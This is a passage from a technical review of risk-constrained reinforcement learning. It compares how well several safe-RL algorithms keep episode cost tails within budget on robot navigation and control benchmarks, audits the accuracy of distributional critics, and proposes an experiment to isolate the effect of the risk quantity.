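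The robots also ran safely without a tail estimate. When Tetteh and Fleming averaged all of OQ-SAC's cost quantiles, Hopper's return rose from 877 to 1,246 and its CVaR was 0.5. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost, was safe on Ant and Walker2d in every run. It was also safe on HalfCheetah with its average-cost target lowered from 25 to 10, and on Hopper with a target of 5, though each of these two results comes from a single run.

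### Navigation among many hazards

OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. Its average episode CVaR ranged from 204 to 468, and its average return never exceeded 4.6. SAC-Lagrangian also failed on all four, but had a lower CVaR than OQ-SAC on three of them.

On PointPush1, the pushing task, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. At α = 0.1, CVaR can't exceed ten times the mean, so the unrounded mean must have been at least 20.4, and nearly all the cost came from the worst ten episodes in each test. When only the worst tenth of episodes incur any cost, episode CVaR is ten times the mean, so a limit of 2.5 on mean cost would be the same as a limit of 25 on episode CVaR.

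Tetteh and Fleming's per-state critic also failed when the multiplier followed realised episode CVaR. In nine configurations, each trained once, episode CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1, even as return fell towards zero.

The gap between per-state and episode bounds can't explain tails this large. As shown earlier, if the discounted Γ is at most 2.5 at every visited state and action, the episode CVaR is at most 52.2. Policies with a CVaR above 130 must therefore have broken the per-state limit too. The same reasoning applies to OQ-SAC, where keeping the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs within 2.5 everywhere would hold the episode CVaR at α = 0.1 to about 120. A per-state penalty may still have pushed these policies in the wrong direction.

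Discounting is also unlikely to be the main cause. In 40 test episodes per task, Tetteh and Fleming found that the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches. A robot that incurs a cost at 40% of its steps has a discounted remaining cost of about 40, which would show clearly in an accurate critic's estimates.

The critics may have been inaccurate, however, because a quarter of each training batch came from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest immediate cost. Unless the algorithm corrects for this, a critic overestimates the risk wherever cost depends partly on chance. The tasks may also be hard for any of these methods. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings that gave the policy its remaining budget as an input, in the style of Sauté RL. These failed too, so missing memory can't be the only problem.

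OQ-SAC was trained on versions of PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one run per version and a fixed multiplier of 0.06. The episode CVaR was 40.9 with one hazard, 82.3 with four, 176.9 with eight and 397.2 with sixteen. Return stayed near 27 up to eight hazards and then fell to 6.8. The run with two hazards was an exception, with a return of −0.4 and a CVaR of 116.2, although 94 of its 100 episodes were within budget. The other six must have had an average cost of at least 177. With only one run per setting, the effect of the hazards can't be separated from chance variation in training.

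### Policies that came close to the limit

McCarthy and colleagues had much better results on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They cut episodes to 400 steps, made each simulated step longer and set the budget to 10, which allows the same cost per step as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. They trained for five million steps, compared with one million in Tetteh and Fleming's main experiments, and ran 100 test episodes for each of ten seeds. The table gives the episode CVaR at the tail mass used in training.

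| Task and tail mass | WCSAC reward | WCSAC episode CVaR | ORAC reward | ORAC episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, α = 0.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

Both methods kept the average episode cost over seeds close to the limit while still doing the task. The standard deviations were 1.5 to 5.4, so some individual policies were probably well over the limit. Both methods used the version of the risk estimate with a shared threshold, not WCSAC's original Γ.

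The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at most 2.5 times that of the worst quarter. ORAC's CVaR of 10.0 for the worst quarter on PointGoal1 therefore implies a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1, or 2.5 times the budget. On the original task, the lowest average CVaR that Tetteh and Fleming report for a standard constrained method is 110, or 4.4 times their budget. So a policy can keep tail costs moderate among hazards of this kind, at least with the modified timing and longer training.

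It is less clear that the tail estimate caused the improvement. At α = 0.5, CVaR can be at most twice the mean. It was about 1.8 times the mean for ORAC on both tasks, and 1.6 and 1.5 times for SAC-Lagrangian. Training on the tail reduced costs throughout the distribution, and reduced the mean proportionally more than the tail. SAC-Lagrangian's mean costs were 15.5 and 19.7, which exceeded its limit of 10 on average cost. A mean-cost method that kept its average near 5 might have had a similar tail, but McCarthy and colleagues didn't test one.

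The building-control task, CityLearn, used a much smaller tail mass of 0.05. With a budget of 720, the episode CVaR was 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC, compared with 861 for SAC-Lagrangian. ORAC and WCSAC, the two policies trained on tail cost, had lower rewards of about −1,300 and −1,420, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian. Monthly costs varied little, so the average cost of WCSAC's worst 5% of episodes was only about 12% higher than its average across all episodes.

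Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on three navigation tasks with ten seeds and 100 episodes per seed. They pooled all 1,000 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst 500, which gives a figure at least as high as the average of the ten policies' CVaRs. With the quantile critic and α = 0.5, the episode CVaR was within budget on all three tasks. It was 7.2 against a budget of 8 on StaticEnv, which has one fixed hazard, and 22.6 on PointGoal and 20.1 on CarButton, both against a budget of 25. With the normal-curve critic, it was within budget only on StaticEnv, at 7.3, and reached 38.3 on PointGoal and 63.0 on CarButton. The quantile version met the CarButton budget but earned a return of 0.6, compared with 21.4 for an agent trained without a cost limit.

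The PointGoal figures are hard to reconcile. The normal-curve version has a mean cost of 37.2, so if its worst 500 episodes average 38.3, the other 500 must average about 36. Costs on randomly generated layouts should vary far more. Nearly every episode would also be over budget, yet Yang and colleagues describe this version as producing only "some unsafe trajectories". The calculation may have averaged some episodes together before picking the worst half, in which case the true average for the worst half is higher.

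Their toy problem, SpyGame, gives cleaner evidence. A spy goes on up to 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take on each. More risk brings more information but leaves more traces. In one version, the total cost is close to normally distributed. In the other, spies who gather too little information in their first five missions retire early, so total costs form two clusters. Yang and colleagues ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. At α = 0.1, policies trained with either critic kept the episode CVaR within budget in the first version, but only the policy trained with the quantile critic did in the second. The risk quantity was the same throughout, so changing the critic was enough to break the limit.

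### Predicted and realised tails

None of the three papers compares the critic's predicted tail with the costs that followed. Yang and colleagues come closest. The normal-curve version's multiplier was low on PointGoal and CarButton, and they infer from this that the critic underestimated the policy's risk.

At α = 1, the normal-curve version uses only the predicted mean, yet its mean episode costs were 40.4 and 65.0 against the budget of 25, so the shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation. The quantile version at α = 1 also penalises mean cost, with the same multiplier rule and discounting, but its mean costs were 23.4 and 24.0. The two critics must have learned different averages. A low multiplier is weak evidence of critic error because it reflects only an average over stored states.

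Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, directly compared predicted distributions with real outcomes. The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and learned distributions of reward with three common kinds of distributional critic. In each of 33 training runs, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies of 49 states and, at each state, played 2,000 continuations for each of the agent's two best actions.

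The audit looks for trade-offs, where neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. If F and G are the two actions' cumulative distribution functions, the size of the trade-off is

∫ |F − G| dx − | ∫ (F − G) dx |

The trade-off is zero when one action is at least as good throughout, in which case every sensible risk measure ranks the actions the same way. Prasad counts a predicted trade-off as refuted if it is larger than the continuations could plausibly support, and as confirmed if the trade-off in the continuations exceeds sampling noise.

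In the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the audit refuted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and the critic. It confirmed no trade-off at any of the 1,617 states in these runs. When Prasad shuffled one type of critic's predictions among the audited states, the refutation rate was about the same, 81% compared with 79%. In some Breakout states, the critic predicted a trade-off even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return.

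The test can detect real risk. Prasad built a corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a guaranteed reward and a gamble with the same mean, and can see how large each gamble is. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs in this corridor, and the critic's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the true values.

Prasad then checked whether the critic's CVaR picked the safer action in states where the continuations showed a clear difference. At α = 0.1, one critic was right 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest it was right 34% of the time, compared with 63%. These figures come from only 27 states in Breakout and 35 in Seaquest. Training an agent to choose actions by CVaR didn't help, since the audit refuted 88% to 98% of its largest predicted trade-offs. Averaging five critics didn't reduce the refutation rate in Seaquest and Asterix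 consistently enough for use as a safety measure, and it led to confirmed trade-offs only in Breakout.

If cost critics behave the same way, λΓ(s,a) may push the policy toward some actions because of differences that exist only in the network's estimates. But the audit covers rewards in games with a handful of actions, not safety costs. Real trade-offs seem to have been rare or tiny in those games, whereas driving past a hazard and driving around it can differ greatly in risk. The audit also compares pairs of actions, while WCSAC's multiplier depends on the level of Γ, which can be wrong even when the ranking of actions is right.

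### An experiment that would isolate the risk quantity

The closest comparison is in an appendix by McCarthy and colleagues. They trained WCSAC at α = 0.5 with its original estimate of Γ and with the shared-threshold version. Over five seeds with a budget of 10, the shared-threshold version lowered the episode CVaR from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1. They attribute the difference to the original estimate being harder to optimise.

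A stricter penalty could produce the same result, and a shared threshold tends to make the penalty stricter. Mean cost and reward also fell, and the episode CVaR stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 times the mean in all four cases. The two versions also have different critic networks, and only the shared-threshold version searches for a threshold in an outer loop. Neither version subtracts the cost accumulated so far from the threshold, so the comparison doesn't test the episode criterion.

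A cleaner experiment would train two agents that differ only in the penalty that the policy loss multiplies by λ:

- per-state version: Γ(s,a)
- episode version: E[(y + Z(s,a) − ν)⁺] / α

Here y is the cost so far, Z(s,a) is the undiscounted remaining cost and ν is the VaR of recent episode costs. Both agents would use the same distributional critic on the same task, and both policies and critics would receive y as an input, so that neither agent had an advantage from remembering past costs. Both would update λ from the realised CVaR of the same number of recent episodes. That number should be in the hundreds, because at α = 0.1 the CVaR of ten episodes is just the cost of the worst one. A third agent with a penalty on average remaining cost would show whether a tail estimate helps.

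The first task should be one where theory predicts that the agents will behave differently, such as the choice at state X based on Lim and Malik's counterexample. If they behave the same there, the experiment is too insensitive to support conclusions about robots. Training should start both from a policy that gambles at X and from one that doesn't, because a threshold taken from a poor policy can prevent training from moving away from that policy. The next task could be McCarthy and colleagues' shortened PointGoal1, where it is known to be possible to keep the tail of episode costs within budget, and where 400-step episodes make it easier to omit discounting.

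The two penalties differ in size, so at a single budget a stricter criterion could again look like a better one. Training at several budgets would make it possible to compare reward at equal episode CVaR. Each policy would need about 1,000 test episodes. Actions would need to be sampled from the policy, as in training, because some of the best constrained policies are stochastic, and always taking their mean action may produce quite different behaviour.

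The experiment should also check the critics by restarting the simulator from saved states and comparing predicted with realised tails. Each restart needs a fresh random seed. Prasad's first audit copied the simulator's random number generator along with the state, so every continuation was identical and all the predicted risk looked false. If the critics pass this check and the episode version earns more reward at the same episode CVaR, the extra reward comes from the choice of risk quantity. If the critics fail, a difference between the agents could come from how the critics' errors affect each penalty.
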